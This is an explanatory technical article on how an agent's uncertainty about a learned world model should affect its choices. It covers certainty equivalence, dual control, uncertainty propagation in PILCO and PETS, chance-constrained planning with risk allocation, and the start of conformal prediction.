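# How uncertainty in a learned world model should shape an agent's choice of actions

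## Why the best estimate is not enough to choose an action

Agents that act on a learned model of the world must choose actions without seeing the world directly. Robotics and control engineering have dealt with this problem for decades, and software agents built on language models now face it too. Such an agent receives observations (camera images, laser scans, the reply from a database), uses them to estimate the state of the world, predicts what its possible actions would lead to, and picks one. The choice should take into account how wrong the estimate may be, and in which direction, but many working systems treat their best estimate as the truth. Control engineers call this shortcut certainty equivalence. It is provably the best an agent can do in some problems, but ruinous in others.

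### From observation to action

A delivery robot has to pass a pedestrian on a pavement. Its detector uses raw signals from the cameras and laser scanner to pick out a person about four metres ahead. The robot combines such detections over time into a state estimate, which is its best guess of where the pedestrian is, how fast they are walking, and where the robot itself is. It predicts the pedestrian's path over the next few seconds, plans its own path to keep clear, and sends commands to the motors. Then new observations arrive and the cycle starts again.

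The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as seeing, thinking and acting, but notes that real robots rarely run it as a single sequence. In its example of a small drone, object detection runs about 30 times a second and the planner 10 times, while the map of the surroundings updates only twice. The map data the planner uses may therefore be half a second old, and may also contain sensor error. Some parts of the cycle may also be neural networks. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a set of tutorial slides by Lindemann and Deshmukh, lists object detection, prediction and control among the learned parts and calls such systems fragile.

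Suppose a software agent has to pay an invoice. It searches the company's records with a tool, which returns an account number for the supplier. This number serves as the state estimate. The agent predicts that money sent to that account will reach the supplier, plans the calls to the banking system, and makes the transfer. But the record may be out of date, or the search may have matched another firm with a similar name.

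Both agents rely on a world model, which is whatever an agent uses to represent the current state of its environment and predict the effects of its actions. The robot's world model is a tracker and a motion predictor. The invoice agent's is much harder to identify. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that language-model agents generally have no explicit model of their environment, only what is implicit in their parameters and the text in their context.

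A state estimate is a single answer, whereas a belief is a probability distribution over the states the agent may be in. For example, a belief might spread probability over the pedestrian's possible positions, or assign 97% to "this is the supplier's account" and 3% to "it is someone else's". Two beliefs with the same best estimate can require different actions because one is more spread out than the other.

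The source of the spread also matters. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and more data would not reduce it. Uncertainty about whether the pedestrian will suddenly turn round is at least partly aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce, as when the robot's detector has seen few people carrying umbrellas. Lin and colleagues stress that the two call for different responses. If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask what the user meant, but if the agent lacks a fact, it should look the fact up or pass the decision on. They also note that the distinction is less clear for tool outputs. An unreliable database's output looks like random noise when the agent reads it, but the agent can often reduce that noise by querying again or checking another source.

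The standard mathematical setting for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, possible observations, a loss for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state and the next observation given the present state and action. The agent sees only the observations. After each one, it updates its belief, which is the probability it assigns to each state. It first adjusts these probabilities for the predicted effect of its last action, then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely. The updated belief contains everything in the history that bears on the decision, so an optimal agent can choose its action from the belief alone.

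Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) recall in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* that finding the optimal rule is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They add that even finding an approximately optimal rule is PSPACE-hard in general.

Robots therefore use methods that need less computation, and a common one is model predictive control. The controller plans a sequence of actions over a limited horizon, carries out only the first, measures again and makes a new plan. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, summarizes this as "plan, act, measure, and replan", with each plan starting from the current state estimate. In its basic form the method is certainty equivalent, which means the controller makes each plan as if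 there were no error. Replanning corrects an error once it shows up in the measurements.

### The invoice in numbers

Suppose a correct payment is worth 10 to the company and a payment to the wrong account costs 1,000. The agent is 97% confident in the account number. It can also ask someone in the accounts department, which takes time worth 2 and establishes whether the number is right.

Paying at once is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 1,000 = −20.3 on average. Asking first is worth 10 − 2 = 8, since the payment then goes to the right place. Leaving the invoice unpaid is worth 0, which is also better than paying at once. An agent that treats its best estimate as certain would value paying at once at 10 and asking at 8, so it would pay.

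If p is the probability that the account number is right, paying is better than asking when 10p − 1,000(1 − p) is more than 8, so p must be above 1,008/1,010, or about 99.8%. The tolerable chance of error is the loss from asking divided by the difference between success and failure, which is 2/1,010, or about one in 500. If a wrong payment would lose only 10, the threshold would be 90%, and paying at 97% would be right. The best estimate is the same account number in both cases, so it alone cannot determine whether to pay or ask.

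This calculation is reliable only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of all the payments about which the agent is 97% confident, 97% should turn out to be correct. If the agent reports 99.9% confidence but is right 97% of the time, it will pay every invoice expecting to gain about 9 on each, but will lose an average of 20.3 on each.

Calibration isn't sufficient either. Lin and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always reports the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which cases will fail. An invoice agent like this would report 97% every time, so the company would have to ask about every invoice, for an average of 8. Suppose instead that the agent could separate the 90% of invoices on which it is right 99.9% of the time from the 10% on which it is right about 71% of the time. Its overall success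 rate would still be 97%, but the company could pay the first group without asking and ask only about the second, which would raise the average to about 8.9.

### When acting on the best estimate is right

Certainty equivalence is convenient, and in some problems it is also optimal. For example, suppose a controller must bring a vehicle from an unknown position x to position 0. It moves the vehicle by u and incurs a loss equal to the square of the remaining distance, (x + u)². If its belief about x has mean m and variance P, the expected loss is (m + u)² + P. The best move is u = −m regardless of P, because uncertainty adds the same amount to the expected loss of every action.

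This also holds over many steps if the dynamics are linear (the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus noise), the cost is quadratic (penalties grow with the square of the deviation and of the control effort), and the noise is Gaussian. The optimal controller then has two separate parts. The first, a Kalman filter, computes the mean of the belief by blending each prediction with the new measurement according to how reliable each is. The second multiplies that mean by the same matrix the controller would use if the state were known exactly.

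So far only the state has been uncertain, but a learned model may also have the dynamics wrong. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) studies fitting a linear model to data and then designing the controller as if the fit were exact. If the estimated matrices are off by at most ε, the extra cost compared with the optimal controller grows as ε², so halving the model error cuts the extra cost to a quarter. The paper proves this both for a controller that sees the state and for one that has to estimate it.

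The loss grows with the square of the model error because cost, as a function of the controller's settings, is flat at its minimum, like the bottom of a bowl. A model error of size ε shifts the settings by an amount proportional to ε, and a small shift away from the best settings raises the cost only in proportion to the square of the shift. Estimation error typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples N, so the loss shrinks as 1/N. Mania and colleagues compared their bound with an earlier one for a controller built to withstand model error. The earlier bound was linear in ε, so the controller that ignored the uncertainty had the better guarantee.

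The result holds only once ε is small, and how small depends on the system. If the true system responds weakly to its input and the fitted model puts that response at exactly zero, no controller designed from the model can steer the system, however close the two values are. At moderate levels of error, the cautious controller performs better.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, have since proved that a form of robust control, which guards against the worst model in a confidence region, also reaches the 1/N rate, though with a larger constant in the bound. Certainty equivalence attains the best possible rate with plentiful data, but with little data it can overfit the errors in the learned model. Robust control can often stabilise the system from a much coarser estimate. Outside the linear case, *Logarithmic Regret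 for Nonlinear Control* (2025) gives conditions under which how well a certainty-equivalent policy performs still depends on how well the fitted model predicts.

An engineer with a good model and a smooth, forgiving problem probably loses little by trusting the estimate, but the invoice problem is not of that kind.

### What breaks it

The most obvious difference is that the robot's losses are asymmetric. In the vehicle example, being a metre too far left is as bad as being a metre too far right. For the robot, passing the pedestrian 30 cm too wide wastes a moment, while passing 30 cm too close may hit them. If each centimetre too close is 99 times as bad as each centimetre too wide, the best plan is to aim at the 99th percentile of where the pedestrian's near side might be, rather than at the mean. If the position error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 cm, that means steering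 about 47 cm wider. This extra room is proportional to the standard deviation, so the best action now depends on the variance as well as the mean.

Hard constraints have a similar effect. Suppose the robot must stay at least one metre from the pedestrian, and the shortest path runs as close as the rule allows. A certainty-equivalent planner puts the path exactly one metre from the pedestrian's estimated position. If errors in either direction are equally likely, the true distance is under a metre half the time. Better sensors would make the violations smaller but just as frequent. The usual fix is to leave enough extra room that the rule holds with a chosen probability, a requirement engineers call a chance constraint.

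Limits on the actions, such as a maximum braking force, cause a subtler problem. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) shows that in a linear quadratic problem with such limits, planning as if each disturbance took its average value remains optimal over a single step. Over longer horizons, it remains optimal only in part of the state space. For example, a plan that leaves no braking force in reserve works if the disturbances stay average, but may fail if they don't.

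An agent should consider how far an action can be undone as well as how likely it is to be wrong. In control, small errors do little harm because feedback allows the robot to correct them. If the robot has placed the pedestrian 20 cm too far left, the next measurement arrives a fraction of a second later and the next plan allows for it. A bank transfer may offer no such correction, so a single wrong decision can cause the full loss.

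Bozkurt and colleagues bound the loss from certainty equivalence in general partially observable problems where costs and dynamics are smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar costs and similar futures. The bound grows with the expected estimation error and with how steeply costs change between states. The invoice is far from the cases where certainty equivalence works well, because account numbers have no useful notion of "nearby": one wrong digit is as bad as ten. If we count any wrong number as distance 1 from the right one, the expected error is 0.03 and the cost can jump by 1,010 over a distance of 1. For a single decision, their theorem then caps the loss at 2 × 1,010 × 0.03 = 60.6. The actual loss is 28.3, the gap between 8 and −20.3, so the bound is correct, but a cap of 60.6 is of little use for a payment worth 10.

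The last feature is the chance to gather information. Bozkurt and colleagues note that if an agent can accept a penalty to learn the true state, a certainty-equivalent policy will never do so. The policy treats the state as already known, so it gives the information no value. This is why the invoice agent never asks, however small the penalty for asking becomes.

Control theorists call an action's influence on later uncertainty its dual effect, after Alexander Feldbaum's observation that a controller has to both steer a system and probe it. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives the example of walking closer to a sign to read it. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, actions move the state but cannot change how precisely the controller will know it, so probing has no benefit. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison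 Tse proposed that certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the dual effect is absent. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) recounts that absence of the effect is sufficient in the class of problems considered, but that Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel found a counterexample in which certainty equivalence is optimal even though the effect is present.

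Wang and colleagues study one of the smallest problems in which the effect appears. A controller applies an input u and observes θu plus noise of variance 1, where θ is an unknown constant. If the controller's belief about θ has variance P before the observation, it has variance P/(1 + Pu²) afterward. When P = 1, an input of 0 leaves the variance unchanged because the observation is only noise, an input of 1 halves it, and an input of 3 reduces it to a tenth.

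Simple caution is therefore a risky way to correct overconfidence. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) compares controllers on a similar toy problem, in which the controller does not know how strongly its input acts. When uncertainty is large, the certainty-equivalent controller may apply useless inputs. A controller that allows for its uncertainty but looks only one step ahead shrinks its inputs as uncertainty grows. This can stop it from learning at all, because small inputs give it little information and its uncertainty stays high. The optimal controller does some probing, but computing how much is generally intractable. Even the one-constant problem of Wang and colleagues usually has no closed-form solution over several steps.

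## Planning with a learned dynamics model under chance constraints

The examples so far needed only one or two predictions, but a robot that plans a few seconds ahead needs many. It predicts the state after the first action, feeds that prediction back into the model to predict the state after the second, and repeats this until the end of the plan. Engineers call this chain of predictions a rollout. Because each prediction starts from the previous one, errors accumulate, and a robot that must stay clear of a wall needs to know how large they may be at each step.

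### How error grows along a rollout

Suppose the delivery robot plans 20 steps ahead, and its model gets the change in sideways position wrong by about 0.1 m per step. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m, they partly cancel. Their variances add up to 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 m², so the standard deviation after 20 steps is √0.2, or about 0.45 m. But if the model is off by 0.1 m in the same direction every time, perhaps because it underestimates how far the robot slides on wet paving, the errors add up to 2 m.

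Uncertainty from bumps in the pavement is roughly aleatoric, and the bumps push the robot a different way at each step. Uncertainty about friction is roughly epistemic, and a wrong coefficient pushes the robot in the same unknown direction at every step. If the coefficient could be off either way and the effect is typically 0.1 m per step, the standard deviation after 20 steps is 2 m. A planner that treats the error as independent noise at each step will calculate 0.45 m, which is too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

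The robot's own dynamics can also amplify or reduce these deviations. If each step multiplies any existing deviation by 1.1, as in a vehicle that swerves further once it starts to swerve, the 0.45 m becomes 1.5 m and the 2 m becomes 5.7 m. If steering feedback removes a tenth of the deviation at each step, they shrink to 0.23 m and 0.88 m. A planner should therefore account for the robot's future corrections. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017) shows in a simulation that predicted uncertainty grows rapidly under a fixed sequence of commands but stays much smaller under a feedback rule. The paper's planner chooses the average commands and adds a feedback rule computed in advance.

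### Carrying uncertainty through the model

The simplest rollout follows the mean prediction and ignores the spread. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe an alternative called PILCO. It models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Given past transitions, the process supplies a mean and a variance for the outcome of any state and action. Leaving aside noise in the system itself, the variance at an input z is

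k(z, z) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k,

where k(z, z) is the variance before seeing any data, k lists how similar z is to each past input, K lists the similarities among the past inputs, and σ² is the noise variance. If z resembles nothing in the data, the subtracted term is close to zero and the variance stays high.

The second step of a rollout is harder to compute than the first because its input is already a distribution, and a Gaussian passed through a nonlinear function is no longer Gaussian. At each step, PILCO computes the exact mean and variance of the result and replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, a method called moment matching. PILCO then adds up the expected costs along the rollout, adjusts the controller to reduce them, runs the controller on the robot, and refits the model with the new data.

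Deisenroth and colleagues tested how much the variance matters on the cart-pole task, in which a cart has to swing up a hanging pendulum and balance it. In simulation, PILCO learned the task with a success rate of 94.52%. The success rate was 0% when they used the same kind of model but discarded its uncertainty. Early data from random controls rarely include states near the upright position, so the model has to extrapolate. Without variances, its long rollouts were essentially arbitrary, and the learning algorithm had nothing to improve on. PILCO with variances also learned to control a physical cart-pole from 17.5 seconds of experience.

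PILCO still makes the mistake described above of treating uncertainty about the model as noise that is independent from step to step. Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge that this can understate the uncertainty, but they add that moment matching usually errs on the side of caution, so it's unclear which effect is larger in a given problem. One remedy is to draw a whole function from the Gaussian process and use it for the entire rollout, so that an error in the friction coefficient stays the same at every step. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) compares this kind of approach with moment matching on the cart-pole.

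Gaussian processes need much more computation as the number of data points or dimensions grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) replaces them with an ensemble of five neural networks in its method, PETS. Each network trains on its own random resample of the data and outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement among the networks represents epistemic uncertainty. To evaluate a sequence of actions, the planner starts 20 imaginary copies of the robot, called particles, at the current state. It moves each particle by sampling from a network's prediction, then averages the rewards. The planner compares many sequences this way at each step of model predictive control.

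Chua and colleagues consider letting each particle either switch to a randomly chosen network at every step or keep the same network for the whole rollout. Suppose the five networks have constant per-step biases with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If particles switch, the biases act like independent noise, and the spread after 20 steps is 0.45 m. If each particle keeps its network, the spread is 2 m. Keeping the same network is right for an error that persists, and it also lets the planner separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The average spread among particles that share a network is aleatoric, and the spread between the networks' averages is epistemic.

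On a simulated running robot, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than one leading model-free method and 125 times fewer than another. Networks that captured both kinds of uncertainty did best on every task except the cart-pole, and a single network without uncertainty did worst. How uncertainty was propagated made only a minor difference, but the choice between 0.45 m and 2 m can still matter for a safety margin, which depends on rare outcomes at the end of a long rollout. Chua and colleagues measured reward while replanning at every step, and average reward depends little on those outcomes.

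### Why planners find the model's mistakes

A planner picks the plan that looks best, either because it is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero over all the plans, but the highest estimate is too high by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 plans, it is too high by about 3.9. A more thorough search therefore makes the overestimate worse, and testing the model on randomly chosen plans won't reveal the problem.

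Learned models tend to make their largest errors where training data are sparse. If no training run crossed a flower bed, for example, the model may predict that the robot can drive over it at full speed, and the planner will take the shortcut. Researchers call this model exploitation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy, or rule for choosing actions, above another that is better in reality. The paper proves that any sufficiently rich set of policies contains such a pair, unless the model ranks all the policies correctly or they all have the same value, either in the model or in reality. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies doesn't rule out such pairs. The reversal may be tiny, though, so the paper also examines how far ahead an agent can plan without a serious one.

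Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest amount of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. No reversal larger than ε on both sides can occur if the planning horizon is at most

H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1, the full reward of one step, a model with δ = 1% has a safe horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 101 steps requires δ = 0.01%, so planning about ten times further requires a model a hundred times more accurate. This worst-case bound assumes a finite number of fully observed states, so many planners will do better. But it shows why a small one-step error isn't enough to justify a long plan.

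One way to discourage exploitation is to charge the planner for relying on doubtful predictions. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, do this for agents that must learn from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot collect more. They train the agent inside the learned model but replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u(s, a) is an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action. If no reward exceeds r_max and future rewards shrink by a factor γ per step, no state can be worth more than r_max/(1 − γ). An error of size u can therefore distort the value of a step by at most γr_max/(1 − γ) × u. Setting λ to γr_max/(1 − γ) makes the penalised return a lower bound on the true return of every policy, so an error can no longer make a policy look better than it is.

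This guarantee requires a large penalty. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99, so an error bound of 0.01 cancels almost all of the maximum reward for a step. The guarantee also requires a valid u, which nobody has for a neural network. In practice, Yu and colleagues tuned λ by hand and set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicted.

One test of the method used a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings showed it running straight ahead, but the new task rewarded it for running at an angle of 30 degrees. With the penalty, the agent's average return was 2,530.9, compared with 2,311.9 for the best recorded run and 13.6 for a similar method without the penalty. On one dataset for a hopping robot, however, the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Imitating the recordings scored 111.9.

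The choice of u may be part of the problem. Each network's predicted variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty, so the penalty can stay small even when the networks make different predictions about where the robot will go, as long as each predicts little noise. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that Yu and colleagues tried only this estimator and that later researchers used measures based on the whole ensemble in the same method. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) penalises epistemic uncertainty directly and applies the method to real robots.

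### From a chance constraint to a margin

Penalties make a risky plan less attractive, but don't limit how likely it is to fail. A chance constraint does. With x for the state, X for the set of safe states and p for the chosen probability, we can write it as

Pr(x ∈ X) ≥ p.

Suppose there is a straight wall beside the robot's path. We can write the safe side as hᵀx ≤ b, where the vector h picks out the robot's position towards the wall and b is the position of the wall. If the predicted state is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, then hᵀx is Gaussian with mean hᵀμ and variance hᵀΣh. The probability of being on the safe side is Φ((b − hᵀμ)/√(hᵀΣh)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is at least p exactly when

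hᵀμ ≤ b − Φ⁻¹(p)√(hᵀΣh).

The planner can now plan for the mean path alone, treating the wall as closer by the amount subtracted from b. Control engineers call this constraint tightening. The margin is the predicted standard deviation at that step multiplied by a factor that depends on the required probability.

For a probability of 95% the factor is 1.64, so the robot needs a margin of 0.74 m at step 20. But this margin limits the risk only at that step, and a designer usually wants to limit the risk for the whole plan. If the robot had a 5% chance of hitting the wall at each of 20 steps, and these chances were independent, it would hit the wall at least once in 64% of runs.

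The union bound (Boole's inequality) is a simple way to do this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent, so the designer can split a 5% risk budget into 20 shares of 0.25%, one for each step. Each step must then be safe with probability 99.75%, for which the factor is 2.81. The margin is 0.28 m at the first step, 0.89 m at the tenth and 1.26 m at the twentieth. If the 0.1 m error is instead a persistent bias of unknown sign, the final margin is 5.6 m.

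These factors assume a Gaussian distribution. If the planner relies only on the mean and variance, it can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution. The інequality bounds the probability of exceeding the mean by k standard deviations or more at 1/(1 + k²). A share of 0.25% requires 1 + k² = 400, so k is almost 20, and the margin at step 20 is about 8.9 m.

Cantelli's inequality has to allow for some strange distributions. The worst one places 0.25% of the probability 20 standard deviations towards the wall and the rest slightly on the other side of the mean. A sum of 20 small independent errors has a very different distribution, so most of the 8.9 m margin is unnecessary here. Splitting the budget also increases the Cantelli margin more than the Gaussian one. Going from a 5% limit to a 0.25% limit multiplies the Gaussian margin by 1.7 and the Cantelli margin by 4.6.

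### Dividing the risk budget unequally

Equal shares are easy to compute but often make a plan more cautious than the limit requires. If the robot drives parallel to the wall, the last step determines how far away it must stay, which is 1.26 m. At that distance the early steps carry almost no risk, because the errors have had little time to grow, yet each has a share of 0.25%. If the robot drives 1.04 m from the wall instead, the risk at the last step is 1.0%, the first five steps together account for less than 0.001%, and all 20 add up to 4.8%. The robot can therefore drive 22 cm closer to the wall and still meet the 5% limit.

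Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams introduced this idea as risk allocation. Their iterative algorithm starts with fixed shares and finds the best plan for them. It then moves risk from steps where the plan stays far from the limits to steps where the limits restrict it, and plans again. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares equal shares with iterative allocation under a total risk budget of 3%. The true probability of failure was far below 3% with equal shares and very close to 3% with iterative allocation. In a newer version, *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), the controller chooses both the shares and the strength of the feedback while it runs.

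Obstacles further complicate planning because the robot can pass on either side. Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011), in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, handle this choice with a branch-and-bound search, which discards whole groups of routes that provably cannot beat the best one found so far. They also give a faster version that returns a nearly optimal plan and a limit on how far it may be from the best. They test the approach on an aircraft avoiding obstacles.

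A robot avoids a rectangular crate if it is beyond any one of the crate's four sides. A planner that divides its risk budget equally among all four sides at each of 20 steps leaves 0.0625% for each side at each step, which raises the final margin from 1.26 m to 1.44 m for no benefit. *A Real-Time Approach for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Dynamic Obstacles* (2020) shows that the split among sides is unnecessary. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) similarly assigns zero risk to the sides that a plan doesn't rely on, without extra optimization.

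Even the best division of the risk budget leaves some slack, because the union bound counts overlapping failures more than once. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) argues that the slack matters little when the budget is small, since it is proportional to the square of the budget. This is true if failures are independent. For example, 20 independent risks of 0.25% give a total risk of 4.88%, compared with the union bound of 5%.

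Along a single rollout, however, failures at different steps overlap heavily. A robot that is beyond the wall's position at step 19 will probably still be there at step 20. If it has crossed the line at any point, it has at least a 50% chance of being beyond it at the end, because later errors are equally likely to push it either way. The chance of ever crossing is therefore at most twice the chance of being across at the last step. At 1.04 m this bound is 2%, rather than 4.8%. A distance of 0.88 m would meet the 5% limit, compared with 1.26 m for equal shares.

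The 5% budget also applies only to one plan. A robot that replans several times a second starts each plan with a new 5%, so the total risk over a day's deliveries could be much higher. But new measurements also let the robot correct errors before they grow to the size predicted for the end of the plan. The calculation above includes neither effect, and a designer who cares about the risk per day has to set a budget for the day.

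### A race car with learned margins

Hewing and colleagues combined a Gaussian process with predictive control and tested it on miniature remote-controlled race cars, which had to drive round a track as fast as possible without hitting the edges. They began with a simple physical model of the car and drove 20 laps with a standard controller that ignored uncertainty. The model was poorly tuned, so the driving was erratic, with some small collisions.

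They then trained a Gaussian process on 325 data points from these laps to learn only the difference between the physical model's predictions and the measured changes in the car's velocities. Every 20 milliseconds, the new controller planned 30 steps ahead, predicted how uncertain the car's position would be at each step, and accordingly narrowed the part of the track the car was allowed to use.

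Over another 20 laps, the average lap time fell from 10.32 to 9.61 seconds and the fastest lap from 9.65 to 9.27 seconds. The average one-step prediction error fell from 0.73 to 0.33. The new controller finished its calculations within the 20-millisecond limit 99.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the old one, which often had to make large changes to its plan. The old controller reached higher top speeds but then had difficulty braking for slow corners.

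The experiment shows that caution need not make a robot slower. But the new controller had both a better model and safety margins, and without a version that had only one of them, it's hard to tell how much each contributed. The margins were also much smaller than a strict chance constraint would require. They widened where the car's predicted position was more uncertain, but Hewing and colleagues chose how large to make them overall. They used one standard deviation in the most uncertain direction, which corresponds to an ellipse that contains the car's position only about 39% of the time. Next to a nearly straight track edge, this margin gives the car about an 84% chance of staying within the edge at each step. They also applied the margins to only the first 20 of the 30 steps, to make the controller less conservative.

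### When the description of the error is wrong

Every margin above comes from a predicted distribution, which may have the wrong shape. If the robot might pass a pedestrian on the left or the right, the distribution of its future position has two peaks, and a single Gaussian fitted to it has its mean between them, where the pedestrian is. Deisenroth and colleagues saw two-peaked predictions early in training on a double pendulum. Their controller learned to avoid situations that produce them, but a planner can't always avoid them. Sampled particles can represent several peaks, but 20 particles are too few to estimate a 0.25% risk reliably, because on average only one particle in 400 would show the failure.

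Another remedy is to guard against every distribution in a family. *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) builds a tree of possible paths by random sampling and limits the worst-case probability of collision, dividing this risk budget with Boole's inequality. When the family contains every distribution with a given mean and variance, the safety margin comes from Cantelli's inequality and can leave the agent much less room to move. Engineers can also avoid assuming a distribution's shape by setting the margin from a model's errors on held-out runs.

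Underestimating the standard deviation is a more serious problem. Cantelli's inequality assumes the correct variance, so it gives no guarantee if the planner has treated a persistent bias as noise or the model is overconfident. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a single neural network tends to be overconfident on inputs unlike its training data. Chua and colleagues found that the variance their networks predicted for such inputs could take arbitrary values. Ensembles help, but networks trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistake.

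This problem is especially important for large learned world models, which predict images or compressed versions of them. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) examined 256 trajectories at each of four levels of difference from the training conditions and found that prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed. Even mild changes in the scene sharply reduced the success of most models, and the paper suggests that unfamiliar inputs cause more failures than the size of the prediction error. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) similarly finds that the visual quality of a model's predictions is a poor measure of how well the model supports planning. Average error on familiar scenes is therefore an unreliable basis for setting a margin in unfamiliar ones.

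Planners can also give these models unfamiliar inputs. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) studies planners that improve a sequence of actions by following the model's gradients. Nothing keeps the actions close to the expert behaviour in the training data, so the search can find sequences that act like adversarial examples (inputs that fool a network). The paper proposes training the model further on corrected versions of the planner's trajectories.

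*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and penalizes states that look unlike the training data. In simulated manipulation tasks, this helped the planner avoid trajectories the data didn't cover. The penalty can keep a robot away from the flower bed, but it doesn't provide a standard deviation for calculating a margin.

*SAFER* (2026), which concerns autonomous driving, points out that an agent kept close to the training data gives up any improvement that lies beyond it. Exploring could find such improvements, but for a car this means failing on the road, so the paper proposes widening the training data instead. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* tries to identify which remedy a given model needs. Its method, CURE, certifies when a model is good enough for planning. If it isn't, CURE recommends giving some training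 data more weight, running more rollouts before acting, or exploring in particular places.

The opposite failure is a margin so large that no plan satisfies it. Suppose the robot has to drive down a corridor 2 m wide. Two walls and 20 steps give 40 constraints, each allowed a 0.125% chance of violation, and the margin at the last step is 1.35 m on each side. The corridor would have to be 2.7 m wider than the robot, so the planner finds no solution, even if a careful driver would get through easily.

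Predicting the errors more realistically is often the best remedy. If the plan accounts for feedback that removes a tenth of the deviation at each step, the two margins together take up about 1.4 m, which leaves 0.6 m for the robot. Better risk allocation also helps, but the original iterative algorithm needs a plan that already meets every limit before it can improve how the risk is divided. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) addresses this by moving risk from steps with some to spare to steps that violate their limits, until it finds a plan that meets them all.

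If there is still no solution, engineers can turn the limit into a soft constraint, which lets the plan enter the margin for a heavy penalty. The robot then always has a plan to follow, but the 5% limit no longer holds. The robot could also stop and wait for better measurements, which is usually safe for a delivery robot on a pavement but not for a car in fast traffic.

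## Building prediction regions from past errors and planning around them

The margins beside the wall and in the corridor depended on a predicted variance, which learned models often get wrong. Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, sets the margin from the model's past errors instead. An engineer runs the model on recorded cases that it did not train on, measures how far off each prediction was, and chooses a margin that would have been large enough in nearly all of them. The result is a prediction region, such as a circle around a pedestrian's predicted position, that contains the true position with a chosen probability. Robotics mostly uses this version, which is called split conformal prediction because it keeps the recorded cases separate from the training cases.

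### From past errors to a bound

Suppose the delivery robot has 19 recorded predictions of where a pedestrian would be one second later, and the largest error was 60 cm. If the next case is of the same kind, each of the 20 errors (the 19 past ones and the new one) is equally likely to be the largest. The new error therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the earlier ones, so 60 cm is a 95% bound. The robot can draw a circle with a radius of 60 cm around its next prediction and plan to stay outside it.

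The general rule starts from a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a prediction matched the outcome. Here the score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. With n calibration scores and an allowed failure probability δ, the radius is the pth smallest score, where

p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The new score is within the radius if it ranks pth or lower among all n + 1 scores. Every rank is equally likely, so this happens with probability p/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. With only 18 past errors and δ = 5%, p would still be 19, but there is no 19th error to use. The radius is then infinite, and the region includes every possible position.

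The one assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the n + 1 cases would not change their joint distribution. Independent cases from the same source are exchangeable, but successive moments in one pedestrian's walk are not, because an error at one moment usually continues into the next. Engineers therefore count each whole trajectory as one case.

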